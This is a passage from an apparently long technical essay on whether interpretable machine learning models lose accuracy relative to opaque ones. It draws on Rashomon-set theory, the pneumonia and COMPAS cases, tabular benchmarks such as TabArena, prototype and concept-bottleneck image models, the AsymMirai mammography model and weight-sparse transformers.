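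Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer route that depends on what analysts do. When a model's error rate rises from 10% to 30%, the variance of its loss from case to case rises from 0.09 to 0.21. Results on the training data then become a worse guide to new cases. An analyst who notices this on validation data switches to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class is good. The support for each step differs:

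| Step | Proof | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Noise makes the loss vary more | Yes, for several kinds of random error in the outcomes | None needed |
| More variation makes training results less reliable | An upper bound on the gap, which nobody can calculate in practice | The gap grew with noise for trees on four data sets |
| Analysts choose a simpler class | No | Validation favored shallower trees as noise increased |
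| More of the simpler class is good | For trees, under two assumptions | The ratio was larger for simpler classes on 19 data sets |
| A large set contains a simple model | Only if simple models lie close to the good complex ones | Indirect evidence from many data sets |

The researchers also added noise directly, reversing up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets. On average, the number of small trees in the Rashomon set increased. The researchers concede that the support for a link between noise and large Rashomon sets comes more from experiments than from tight theorems.

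#### From many good models to a simple one

The last step matters most to anyone who wants a readable model. Semenova and her coauthors began with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of a class of 100,000 models are good, 526 randomly chosen models are enough for a 99% chance that the best of them performs nearly as well as the best in the class. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156.

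However, readable models are not a random sample. All additive models fail on the two medicines for the same reason, so adding more of them doesn't help. The 2019 paper therefore also proves a theorem without assuming random sampling. Imagine the good models as a region on a map and the simple models as villages, with every point in the region within a kilometer of a village. If several separate circles of one-kilometer radius fit inside the region, each must contain a village. The proof also requires that similar models have similar losses.

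The theorem depends on how closely the simple models are spaced among all possible models. Decision trees, like the earlier grid of cells, need many more boxes as the number of variables grows. If a tree divides the possible cases into N boxes and there are d input variables, the guaranteed error for a smooth function shrinks only as N^(−1/d). With 20 variables, halving that error takes about a million times as many boxes, which makes the tree too large for anyone to read. The theorem is therefore more reassuring when the outcome depends mostly on a few variables. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice.

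They offer a rule of thumb instead, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* also recommends. Developers should try several very different methods, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If all of them perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a readable model is worth searching for.

#### How far the argument reaches

A high Rashomon ratio doesn't guarantee good predictions. A class that contains only one model, even a useless one, has a ratio of 100%, because that model is the best in its class. Analysts can guard against this by comparing the classes on validation data, which shows whether the simpler class predicts at least as well as the complex one. But the model chosen this way may still be too complex to understand. In one of the experiments, noise reduced the best number of trees in a boosted model, and even a model with fewer trees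 can have far too many to follow.

More data also weakens part of the argument. In the 2023 paper, the bound on the gap between error on training cases and error on new ones depends mainly on the variance divided by the number of examples, so if noise doubles the variance, doubling the data roughly offsets it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that analysts facing noisy outcomes would have to simplify their models even if a complex process had generated the data. This argument is convincing for a hospital with a few thousand records but less so for a bank with a hundred million.

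Rudin limits the thesis to noisy problems. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so its label isn't random, and she accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. Breiman's figures fit this division fairly well. The forest helped enormously with letters, which have a right answer, and very little with diabetes. (The glass data fits less well, since the error was high and the forest still removed over a quarter of it.)

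Language doesn't fit the pattern either. The next word of a text is often unpredictable, and the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models has a separate term for this noise. Yet large networks still predict text far better than small ones, so noise alone can't make a simple model competitive. The amount of data also matters, as does how well simple models can approximate complex ones.

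### When reading a model improves the data

Both the constraint argument and the Rashomon argument compare models on a fixed data set, but in practice developers can change the data. Rudin's team worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, such as manhole fires, from dispatchers' notes and cable records that went back more than a century. On any fixed version of the data, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated. Fixing these improved accuracy far more than changing the algorithm had.

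This doesn't refute the constraint argument, because even with clean data, the best of all models is at least as good as the best readable one. But the comparison shows that a developer who starts with a black box may never get clean data. It comes from a single project whose team favored readable models, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Conditions for a real tradeoff

The philosophers Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that a tradeoff requires two things. The two aims must conflict, so that nobody can fully achieve both. The choice must also be hard, meaning that each option is better than the other in some relevant respect.

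They know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict in this way. By contrast, mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness can't be satisfied together. A similar proof would be difficult here because accuracy has a precise definition and interpretability doesn't. The constraint argument doesn't fill this gap, since it proves only that interpretability can't improve the best achievable accuracy. (Grote and Buchholz list Dziugaite and colleagues among those who take the tradeoff for granted, but their analysis explicitly allows for a loss, a tie or a gain.)

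Grote and Buchholz nevertheless assume that there is a tradeoff in general and look for ways out of it in particular cases:

- Developers may achieve both aims at once, as with a three-rule model that Rudin reports to be as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting reoffending.
- One aim may clearly matter more. AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, and scientists can treat its predictions as hypotheses to test in the laboratory. For now, they have good reason to choose the most accurate model.
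- An opaque model may come first and a readable one later, once researchers have learned which parts of the first model matter. Nobody had yet tried this with AlphaFold when they wrote.
- Developers may build expert knowledge into a neural network, for example by making it compare parts of a mammogram with typical cases. Grote and Buchholz admit that this changes what "interpretable" means, since the network is no longer simple.

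Deciding whether accuracy or interpretability matters more works well when the group that makes the choice also lives with it, as in protein research. In lending, the lender may clearly prefer accuracy while a refused applicant clearly prefers a reason, and they remain in conflict even though each knows which matters more to them.

### The cost in expert labor

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, accept that an interpretable model can often match an opaque one's accuracy, but only after specialists have built a good deal of knowledge about the subject into it. On their account, the tradeoff is then between interpretability and expert work, which accuracy figures don't measure.

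That work is scarce in their field. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, took until 2019 to publish its first image of a black hole, from data collected in 2017, and until 2024 to publish an image from its 2018 data. Planned telescopes will collect far more data. Machine learning is attractive mainly because it could clear this backlog, and requiring a readable model would use up the expert time that machine learning was supposed to save. Physicists also disagree about accuracy. Some researchers at the Large Hadron Collider expect a general tradeoff between performance and interpretability, while a study of astronomical catalogs found that machine learning produced results about as good as those of existing methods.

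Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers can rely on opaque methods as long as independent methods check the results. An applicant for a phone contract has no independent way to check the lender's result. She depends on the lender to do the extra work, and the lender may have little reason to do it. Rudin notes that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if a simple, public model worked equally well.

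## Interpretable and opaque models compared on tabular data

A simple, public model is most likely to work as well as an opaque one on tabular data. Columns such as income or blood pressure already have a meaning, so people can read a rule that uses them. Researchers have compared the two kinds of model on hundreds of tables, but people who argue about the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability still often cite two older cases, one about pneumonia and one about crime.

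### The pneumonia model that nobody used

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project in which American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method in the project, which learned if-then rules, produced the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

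Asthma patients with pneumonia died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because a model predicted they were at low risk would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned this pattern. They could have corrected it for asthma, but it might have contained similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They decided the network was too risky and chose logistic regression.

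Held-out data could not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care. Removing the asthma effect would probably have lowered a model's test score while making it safer. The network's AUC measured how well it predicted deaths under existing care, but the hospital wanted to use its predictions to change that care.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model, with extra terms for some pairs of variables, on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest. A doctor could see the asthma effect in the model, along with similar effects for heart disease and chest pain, and could remove any of them by deleting a term. Logistic regression scored 0.843, well above its earlier 0.77. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have come from how the earlier team prepared the data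 or trained the models, not from using a readable model.

### Three rules against COMPAS

COMPAS gives American courts a score from 1 to 10 for a defendant's risk of reoffending, and its maker keeps the formula secret. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists* (2017), Angelino, Rudin and colleagues searched for a short list of rules that could do the same job, using records from Broward County, Florida. One such list predicts a new arrest within two years for:

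- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses
- anyone with more than three prior offenses

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. Like COMPAS, it is right about two-thirds of the time. Dressel and Farid (2018) tested a similarly simple model, a logistic regression that used only age and the number of prior convictions. On data about 7,214 Broward County defendants, it was right 66.8% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65.4% of the time.

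Neither figure is impressive, because 45% of the defendants in the data reoffended within two years, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right 55% of the time. Even the 45% is doubtful. Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica, the news organization that compiled the records, had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders, and put the true rate at about 36%. If Rudin's argument about noise and Rashomon sets is right, simple and complex models will often tie on an outcome this hard to predict.

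COMPAS may also be a poor comparison for testing whether complexity improves accuracy. It is a black box because it is secret, and its maker has said that the risk score uses only six inputs, so the formula could be quite simple. Matching it with a simple model shows that secrecy did not make its predictions more accurate. Dressel and Farid tested complexity better by training a more flexible model, a nonlinear support vector machine, on seven variables. It was right 65.2% of the time, slightly less often than the two-variable model.

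The three rules are readable, but that doesn't make them fair. A 19-year-old man with no record can see that the rules would make a different prediction for a woman of the same age, and he can object. But he couldn't tell from the rules whether the arrest records are biased in the way Creel describes.

### Results across many data sets

Two cases can't show how often interpretable models match opaque ones in accuracy. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. Their search for good settings for each model took 68,500 runs in all. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. This is evidence against the claim that every accurate model is opaque, but opaque models could still be slightly more accurate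 on most data sets.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers that tried both kinds of model on a total of 430 real tabular data sets, and similarly found that neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to perform better on data sets that were larger or had more input variables, which fits the calculation by Dziugaite and colleagues in which the richer class of models performs better once there is enough data. This advantage narrowed over time.

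By contrast, INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reverses the main result of the study it describes, a comparison by researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp. The article says that a readable model could replace an opaque one without losing accuracy on almost 70% of the data sets. In the study, the best opaque model beat the best readable one on 69% of the 90 data sets, and the readable model matched or beat it on the other 31%. The article's advice to try a readable model first still makes sense because the difference was small on most data sets, though it was very large on a few.

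The design of that study probably made the gap look bigger than it needed to be:

- Its readable models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions with at most seven elements, such as seven rules. It left out additive models, which are usually more accurate. (It also left out boosted trees, which would have helped the opaque side.)
- The researchers picked the best model on each side by its test results, which is the mistake that Hanada warns about. There were up to six opaque candidates and only three readable ones, so the opaque side had more chances to get lucky.

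The gap was larger where no straight boundary separated the two outcomes well, and smaller where the data contained more noise. Training readable models on an opaque model's predictions instead of the real outcomes made them slightly more accurate on average, perhaps because the opaque model had already filtered out some of the noise.

#### Choosing among readable models

Accuracy also varies among readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares only readable methods, using 137 data sets where the outcome is a number and 79 where it is one of two categories. Its count of sixteen methods includes four twice because they handle both tasks. For numbers, the explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were consistently the best. For categories, the methods had no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a data set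 did not help predict which would perform best. A developer who wants a readable model for loan refusals therefore has to try several.

Methods that search for especially compact models also took much longer to train, which supports the version of the tradeoff based on limited labor and computing.

A study of traffic prediction scored each model's interpretability by combining measures such as the number of parameters with people's rankings. Among readable models, the easier ones to read predicted less accurately, but the score had no clear relation to accuracy among opaque models. A developer who has given up on reading the model may therefore gain no accuracy by making it more complicated.

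### Pretrained networks take the lead

Most of these comparisons used opaque models trained from scratch on each table. For many years, the strongest such models were usually boosted trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of those before it. Neural networks already trained on other tables now do better on standard benchmarks.

The best-known are the TabPFN models from the company Prior Labs. Their developers use a program that invents tables by drawing random diagrams of cause and effect and generating rows from them. They then train a transformer to predict missing outcomes in these tables. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar network whose first stage of training alone used 32 million tables (500,000 steps with 64 tables each). A lender gives such a network a table of past loans and a new applicant's details, and it predicts the outcome without changing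 its weights.

This makes the prediction opaque in an unusual way, because the lender never trains a model of its own customers. The rule behind a refusal depends on both the network, which has 220 million parameters in TabPFN-3.5, and every past loan in the table. Cheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that these networks finish with a fairly simple step, comparing the new case with the labeled ones. In principle, a lender could therefore tell an applicant which past borrowers she resembled. But the earlier layers determine what counts as a resemblance, and they are no easier to interpret than those in other networks.

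#### The current ranking

Researchers introduced a benchmark for such comparisons in *TabArena* (2025) and have kept adding methods. It has 51 data sets, 38 with categories to predict and 13 with numbers. Each method gets an Elo rating, as in chess, and the difference d between two ratings gives the share of contests that the higher-rated method should win:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1,000. The benchmark also reports improvability, the share of a method's error that would be eliminated by switching to the best method for each data set. The last column of the table converts improvability into AUC for a hypothetical data set on which the additive model scores 0.900 and every method has its average improvability. The ratings are from October 2026, when Cheng and colleagues published the full list of 99 methods. Their own network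 ranked 11th, so they had no obvious reason to favor the top methods.

| Method | Type | Elo rating | Improvability | AUC in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained network | 1,957 | 4.4% | 0.917 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained network | 1,859 | 7.6% | 0.914 |
| RealMLP | Network trained on each table | 1,476 | 15.1% | 0.907 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% | 0.904 |
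| Explainable boosting machine | Additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% | 0.900 |
| Random forest | Many trees that vote | 1,173 | 22.7% | 0.897 |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% | 0.880 |

(All except the two pretrained networks are blends of several versions with carefully chosen settings. A blend of additive models is harder to read than a single one, and the best single version had a rating of 1,220.)

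The additive model beats the random forest, which Breiman favored. It should also beat the linear model on 82% of data sets, so a developer who compares an opaque model only with a linear one will greatly overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Boosted trees should beat the additive model on about 71% of data sets, and TabPFN-3.5 should beat it on 97%.

### How far the gap has reopened

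Pretrained networks have widened the gap between the top-rated model and the explainable boosting machine on this benchmark. When TabArena launched in June 2025, the leader, RealMLP, was 277 points ahead of the explainable boosting machine. The current leader is 703 points ahead. These leads aren't strictly comparable, because ratings depend on which other methods take part. LightGBM's rating, for example, fell from 1,532 to 1,411 over the same period as stronger methods joined. But the explainable boosting machine's improvability also rose from 14.4% to 20.6%, which means that the best available methods had moved further ahead of it.

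A win rate counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so a rate of 97% doesn't show how large the wins were. In the example with an AUC of 0.900, the additive model would wrongly rank 100 out of every 1,000 pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, while TabPFN-3.5 would wrongly rank 86. That difference could be worth a lot of money to a bank with millions of customers, but a small clinic might reasonably prefer the model it can check for mistakes like the asthma pattern.

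Improvability can also exaggerate differences, because it measures them relative to the remaining error. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) points to two data sets, on contaminated hazelnut spread and Polish bankruptcies, where the leading models have an AUC above 0.997. Going from 0.997 to 0.998 removes a third of the error but hardly matters to most users.

The gap is larger when the outcome is a number. On the 13 such data sets, the additive model's rating was 1,150, compared with 1,515 for LightGBM and 2,144 for TabPFN-3.5. By a calculation like the one used for the table, TabPFN-3.5's typical error would be about 14% smaller than the additive model's. Even the best readable methods for predicting numbers can therefore be considerably less accurate than the best opaque ones.

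Readable models have also lost some of their practical advantage. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 takes about two seconds per thousand rows to prepare for a new table on a machine with a powerful graphics processor. In *TabArena*'s original tests, an explainable boosting machine took five seconds per thousand rows with default settings, but finding good settings took more than 22 minutes per thousand rows. A developer who is short of time may now get the most accurate model with the least work.

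#### Where the networks do less well

TabArena mostly tests models on cases that resemble their training data. Lenders rarely work with such cases, because they have to predict next year's defaults from past loans. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tests on later periods and on groups absent from the training data, such as patients from a new hospital. Prior Labs found that ordinary neural networks trained on each table still did best on those tests and on tables with more than 100,000 rows, though TabPFN-3.5 had narrowed their lead.

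Simple models may trail by less on such data. Judging by the ratings on BeyondArena's 98 classification data sets, the best linear model would beat CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, about 22% of the time. On TabArena, it would beat LightGBM 8% of the time. The comparison is rough because TabArena's figure also covers numerical outcomes and the two benchmarks include different sets of rivals.

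Advice about large tables has quickly become outdated. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* recommends boosted trees for two-category data sets with more than 44,000 rows, but stresses that this is only a tendency. A benchmark by the commercial site AIMultiple, updated in October 2026, found that boosted trees no longer catch up with pretrained networks on large tables. On tables with over 10,000 rows of purely numerical data, three pretrained networks had an average AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.970 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost.

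The same benchmark shows how much a simple model's performance depends on the type of data. On numerical tables with at most 1,000 rows, logistic regression scored 0.912, close to the leading network's 0.937. On small tables that mixed numbers and categories, it scored only 0.775.

The older finding that an additive model usually comes close to boosted trees still holds. Rudin's stronger claim, that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on this kind of data, is harder to defend now that the complex model can be a pretrained network. How much this weakens the claim depends on whether a difference in the second decimal place of the AUC matters to the user.

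### Readable rules for some cases only

A developer can use an interpretable model for some people and a black box for others. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, study trees that predict some outcomes and pass the remaining cases to a black box. Each leaf of the tree is labelled "yes", "no" or "defer". An applicant who reaches a "no" leaf gets a complete explanation, because everyone who gives the same answers is also refused. An explanation that only approximates a black box near one case doesn't guarantee that other applicants who match it will be refused too.

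The developer sets a price, λ, for each case that the tree defers. A leaf with n training cases should defer if

(black box's errors) + λn < (errors of the leaf's own best answer)

Suppose 200 past borrowers reached a leaf, and 150 of them repaid. Predicting repayment for all of them produces 50 errors, while the black box makes 30. With λ at 0.05, the errors and penalty for deferring total 30 + 10 = 40, so the tree defers to the black box. With λ at 0.15, they total 30 + 30 = 60, so the tree uses the leaf's prediction. A higher λ means that more people get an explanation, but also that more predictions are wrong.

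Schwartz and colleagues tried three ways to build such trees. The simplest grows an ordinary tree and then decides which leaves should defer. The other two account for deferral while building the tree, one of them by an exhaustive search. On 15 real data sets, the three methods' error rates were within 0.6 percentage points of one another on average. They differed by up to 10.9 points on several small data sets, but no method consistently had the lowest error. The simple method works well when the black box is about equally accurate everywhere, because it then matters little which hard cases the tree defers. The more elaborate methods helped on an artificial data set where the black box was much more accurate in some regions than in others.

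In a test with bird species, a decision tree with up to eight questions in a row matched the accuracy of a model whose final stage was a network with 60,000 parameters. The tree classified 57% of cases and deferred the other 43% to the black box. For the deferred cases, the tree showed only why it had deferred.

That split could be awkward in lending. The tree would tend to keep the clear cases and defer those where applicants with similar answers had different outcomes. People near the borderline, who may have the most reason to ask why they were refused, would be the least likely to get an answer. A lender could set a high price for deferring refusals and a low one for deferring approvals, since few people demand an explanation for getting a loan. (Schwartz and colleagues use a single price for all cases.)

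### Readable rules with unreadable variables

A short rule can still be unclear to the person it affects. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of an applicant who learns that a lender refused her because her income was below 40,000 and her "character" was too low. She can't check or improve her character score without knowing what it measures. The lender's analysts may know this and therefore understand the same rule.

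In comparisons of accuracy, a model usually counts as interpretable because of its form, such as the number of rules or the absence of complicated interactions, regardless of whether users understand its variables. An additive model would qualify even if only a chemist could explain its variables.

Rossberg and colleagues measured the problem with a questionnaire in which people rated, on a five-point scale, how well they understood each variable, including how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. They collected ratings for two data sets, one about customers who leave a phone company and one about detecting smokers from medical measurements. They used an ordinary selection method to find the ten most useful variables, then trained models on the five of these that people understood best. For comparison, they also trained models on the five most useful variables, regardless of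 how well people understood them.

They report that the models with understandable variables still classified cases well and seemed to give clearer explanations. They have not yet tested those explanations on users, and the people who rated the variables were not necessarily phone customers or patients. Someone who sees a doctor regularly may understand a blood test that baffles most people, so a developer would need ratings from the people who will receive the predictions.

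## What readable image and language models give up

A column in a table usually has a meaning of its own, but a single pixel reveals little about what a picture shows, such as whether an animal is a Samoyed or a white wolf. Words have meanings of their own, but "bank" has several, and "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence. A readable model of images or text therefore has to turn pixels or words into variables that people can understand before it can apply a readable rule to them.

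In practice, readable image and language models use a deep network for the first stage of processing. Developers can pass the network's output through a readable final stage or restrict the network's own weights. Either way, the model is only partly readable, and how much accuracy it loses depends on how strictly developers enforce these constraints.

### Comparing parts of a picture with examples

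Birdwatchers often justify an identification by pointing to a head or a wing that looks typical of the species. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network that works in a similar way, called a prototypical part network or ProtoPNet. They tested it on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that much of the later research also uses. The model classifies a photograph in four steps:

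1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a list of several hundred numbers.
2. The model holds ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. Each prototype is the list of numbers for one cell of a training photograph, such as the head of a particular woodpecker.
3. For each prototype, the model finds the closest of the 49 cells and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.
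4. For each species, the model multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 for similarity to a prototype head, and the wing scored 4.392 for similarity to a prototype wing. A reader can compare the matching parts side by side and check the sum.

The prototypes start as arbitrary lists of numbers. Training pulls them toward cells from photographs of their own species and away from cells from photographs of other species. The developers then replace each prototype with the nearest cell from a real training photograph of its species, so that the reader sees the same picture the model uses for comparison.

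Chen and colleagues added prototypes to six standard image networks and compared each with its unrestricted version:

| Underlying network | Unrestricted | With prototypes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

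Prototypes raised accuracy in the two weakest networks and lowered it in the other four. The best accuracy among the six fell about two points, from 82.3% without prototypes to 80.2% with them. Adding up the scores of three prototype models raised accuracy to 84.8%, but that leaves a reader with 6,000 prototypes to examine, and combining three unrestricted networks would probably have raised accuracy too.

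The gap seems to have stayed small. A newer design in *Diverse by Design* (2026) reaches 81.7% with DenseNet-161, although the comparison with the 2018 figures is rough because researchers prepare the photographs differently.

The weak point is the word "similar". The model compares lists of numbers from an ordinary deep network, and nobody can read those lists. A person who sees two red heads side by side will assume that the color matched, when the network may have responded to the texture or the lighting. (Pretrained networks for tables have the same problem when they compare an applicant with past borrowers.)

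Accuracy doesn't show how well prototypes work as explanations. The design in *OPAL* (2026) includes two constraints that keep prototypes distinct and tie each one to a single region of the picture. Removing both lowered accuracy only slightly, but the prototypes matched the same part of the bird much less consistently. *ProtoQuant* (2026) reports a test with artificial birds, whose parts researchers can remove or change to see whether the explanation changes accordingly. Its design scored 0.73, while ProtoPNet scored only 0.48.

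### Naming the concepts first

With prototypes, the reader must work out what two pictures have in common. A concept bottleneck model uses named attributes instead. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), a network first predicts 112 attributes of a bird, such as its wing color and beak shape, and a second stage predicts the species from those attributes alone. Training therefore needs two sets of labels and two losses, one for the attributes and one for the species.

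The names also let people correct the model. If it gives "curved beak" a score of 0.9 and an expert sees that the beak is straight, she can change the score to 0 and rerun the second stage. The 2020 paper reported accuracy competitive with ordinary networks on birds and on grading knee x-rays for arthritis.

#### Information that leaks past the names

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and its exact value can carry information unrelated to the concept. Scores of 0.81 and 0.84 for "curved beak" both mean "probably yes", but training can make the second stage treat them as signs of different species. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", because the team helps it predict that the person is male.

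Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that one form, task leakage, occurs when a concept score contains more information about the final answer than the true concept does. Some designs also have a side channel that carries information from the picture to the final stage, bypassing the concepts.

The named concepts seem to leave much of these models' accuracy unexplained. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on people's descriptions of each bird, without the photographs. The best classifier identified species with 37.5% accuracy, while widely used concept models report more than 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict limit on what the concepts can explain, because a single online worker described each photograph and made mistakes, and a network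 may detect finer differences than a yes-or-no label can express.

The way developers label the concepts is part of the explanation. They usually take a majority vote within each species and give every photograph of that species the same labels, so a bird can be labeled as having red legs even when its legs are hidden. These labels match the worker's description of the individual photograph in only about 82% of cases. A network that recognizes the species from any cue can infer all 112 labels and score 100% on concepts without examining the features they describe.

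To find out where the extra information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They then froze the scores and trained a simple linear model to predict the species from them:

| What each concept score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| A patch of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
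| A patch of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| A patch of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores contained about as much information as the human descriptions. When the researchers also trained these scores to help predict the species, accuracy on species rose to 55% but accuracy on concepts fell to 70.6%.

Even with small patches, the model did not always use the right part of the image. With the shared species labels, the strongest evidence for a head concept was near the head 80% of the time, but the strongest evidence for a body concept was near the body only 18% of the time. The model often used the head to predict wing and tail concepts, because heads are a good guide to species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

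How much accuracy a readable image model loses therefore depends on what the reader requires. A model that only displays named scores loses little, while one whose scores mostly reflect visible details loses almost 30 points in this experiment. Some of that loss is unrelated to readability, since a small patch can't show the shape of a whole bird, and a longer list of concepts might recover some of it.

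The scores that concept embedding models display can mislead users. These models represent each concept internally as a list of numbers but show the user a single score. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to, the score fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A user watching the scores would have had little idea why the prediction changed.

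#### Is leakage always bad?

Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. A birdwatcher who only wants the right name needn't object to it. But it defeats the purpose for someone who wants an explanation or wants to correct the model. If the score for "curved beak" has come to mean "looks like this species", an expert who changes it after inspecting the beak also changes something she didn't intend to.

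Developers can at least test for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) describes shuffling the concept labels between photographs, which makes them useless as descriptions, and then retraining the model. If the retrained model still predicts well, its accuracy can't come from what the concepts mean. In the paper's tests, the proposed design showed no sign of leakage, but an older type of model that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly.

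A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model relies on its concepts either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on two measures of leakage. One design scored almost zero on both because it predicted the answer directly from the image, so its concepts carried no extra information about the answer.

*AnyBottle* (2026) selects its concepts from directions that a sparse autoencoder finds, without human labels. It matches the accuracy of an unrestricted network on most of six image collections and stays within two points on two others, one of dogs and one of skin lesions. But given the bird results, equal accuracy is weak evidence that a person can rely on the concepts.

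### A cancer risk model and its simpler version

Mirai is a deep network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from mammograms. Its developers trained it on images from 56,786 patients, and researchers have since tested it on data from seven hospitals on three continents. It predicts better than the standard risk formulas, but Jon Donnelly of Duke University said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America that "no one knew how it made its decisions".

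Mirai evidently relies on differences between the left and right breasts, which Donnelly's team first noticed by accident. Mirai needs pictures of both breasts, but some public collections show only one breast per patient. When the team filled the gap with mirror images, Mirai rated everyone as low risk. The team then mirrored complete examinations, and Mirai still predicted low risk, even for breasts with lesions that needed attention.

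Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around that finding. It keeps the first part of Mirai, which turns each image into a grid of learned features, but discards the transformer that combines them. Instead, it subtracts the features of one breast from those of the other at matching locations, finds the largest difference in each of the two standard views, and averages the two differences. A radiologist sees a red box around the place that produced the score.

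| Prediction | AUC, Mirai | AUC, AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer within 1 year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Cancer within 3 years | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Cancer within 5 years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Donnelly and colleagues call this similar performance. For the one-year prediction, out of 1,000 pairs of a patient who developed cancer and one who didn't, AsymMirai ranks about 210 wrongly and Mirai about 160. AsymMirai therefore makes nearly a third more mistakes, a statistically significant difference. Still, one subtraction preserves a striking amount of the transformer's performance.

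The red box makes some errors visible. In one false alarm, the technician had left an implant out of one image, and in another, the breast was badly positioned. In both cases, the two sides looked different for reasons unrelated to cancer. A radiologist could notice this and disregard the score. Mirai correctly rated the patient with the implant as low risk, but it also gave the badly positioned patient a high score, and its users could not see why.

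The box can also show when to trust the model. Among 183 patients for whom AsymMirai kept highlighting roughly the same tissue from one examination to the next, its three-year AUC was 0.92. This is promising but needs testing on new patients, because the group is small and the researchers appear to have chosen the cut-off for "the same tissue" after seeing how it affected the results.

AsymMirai is readable only from the subtraction onward. A radiologist can see where the breasts differ, but not which learned features differ there or why they matter. Making the model readable also did not close the accuracy gap between white and African American patients. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.73 for white patients and 0.63 for African American patients, compared with 0.77 and 0.69 for Mirai.

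Researchers have since improved the shared first stage without making it readable. *Mammo-FM* (2025) still describes Mirai's internal features as opaque, and rebuilds both models on a newer image network trained on mammograms and radiologists' reports.

### Training a language model with few connections

A model that identifies birds can work with a hundred concepts, but a language model may have to write about any subject. One approach is to let the model learn its own concepts during training and make its computation simple enough to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing almost all of a transformer's weights to be zero.

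In an ordinary network, a neuron connects to thousands of others. If most of its weights are zero, it can take in or pass on only a few numbers, which makes it harder for training to spread one concept over many neurons or to mix several concepts in one neuron, as in superposition.

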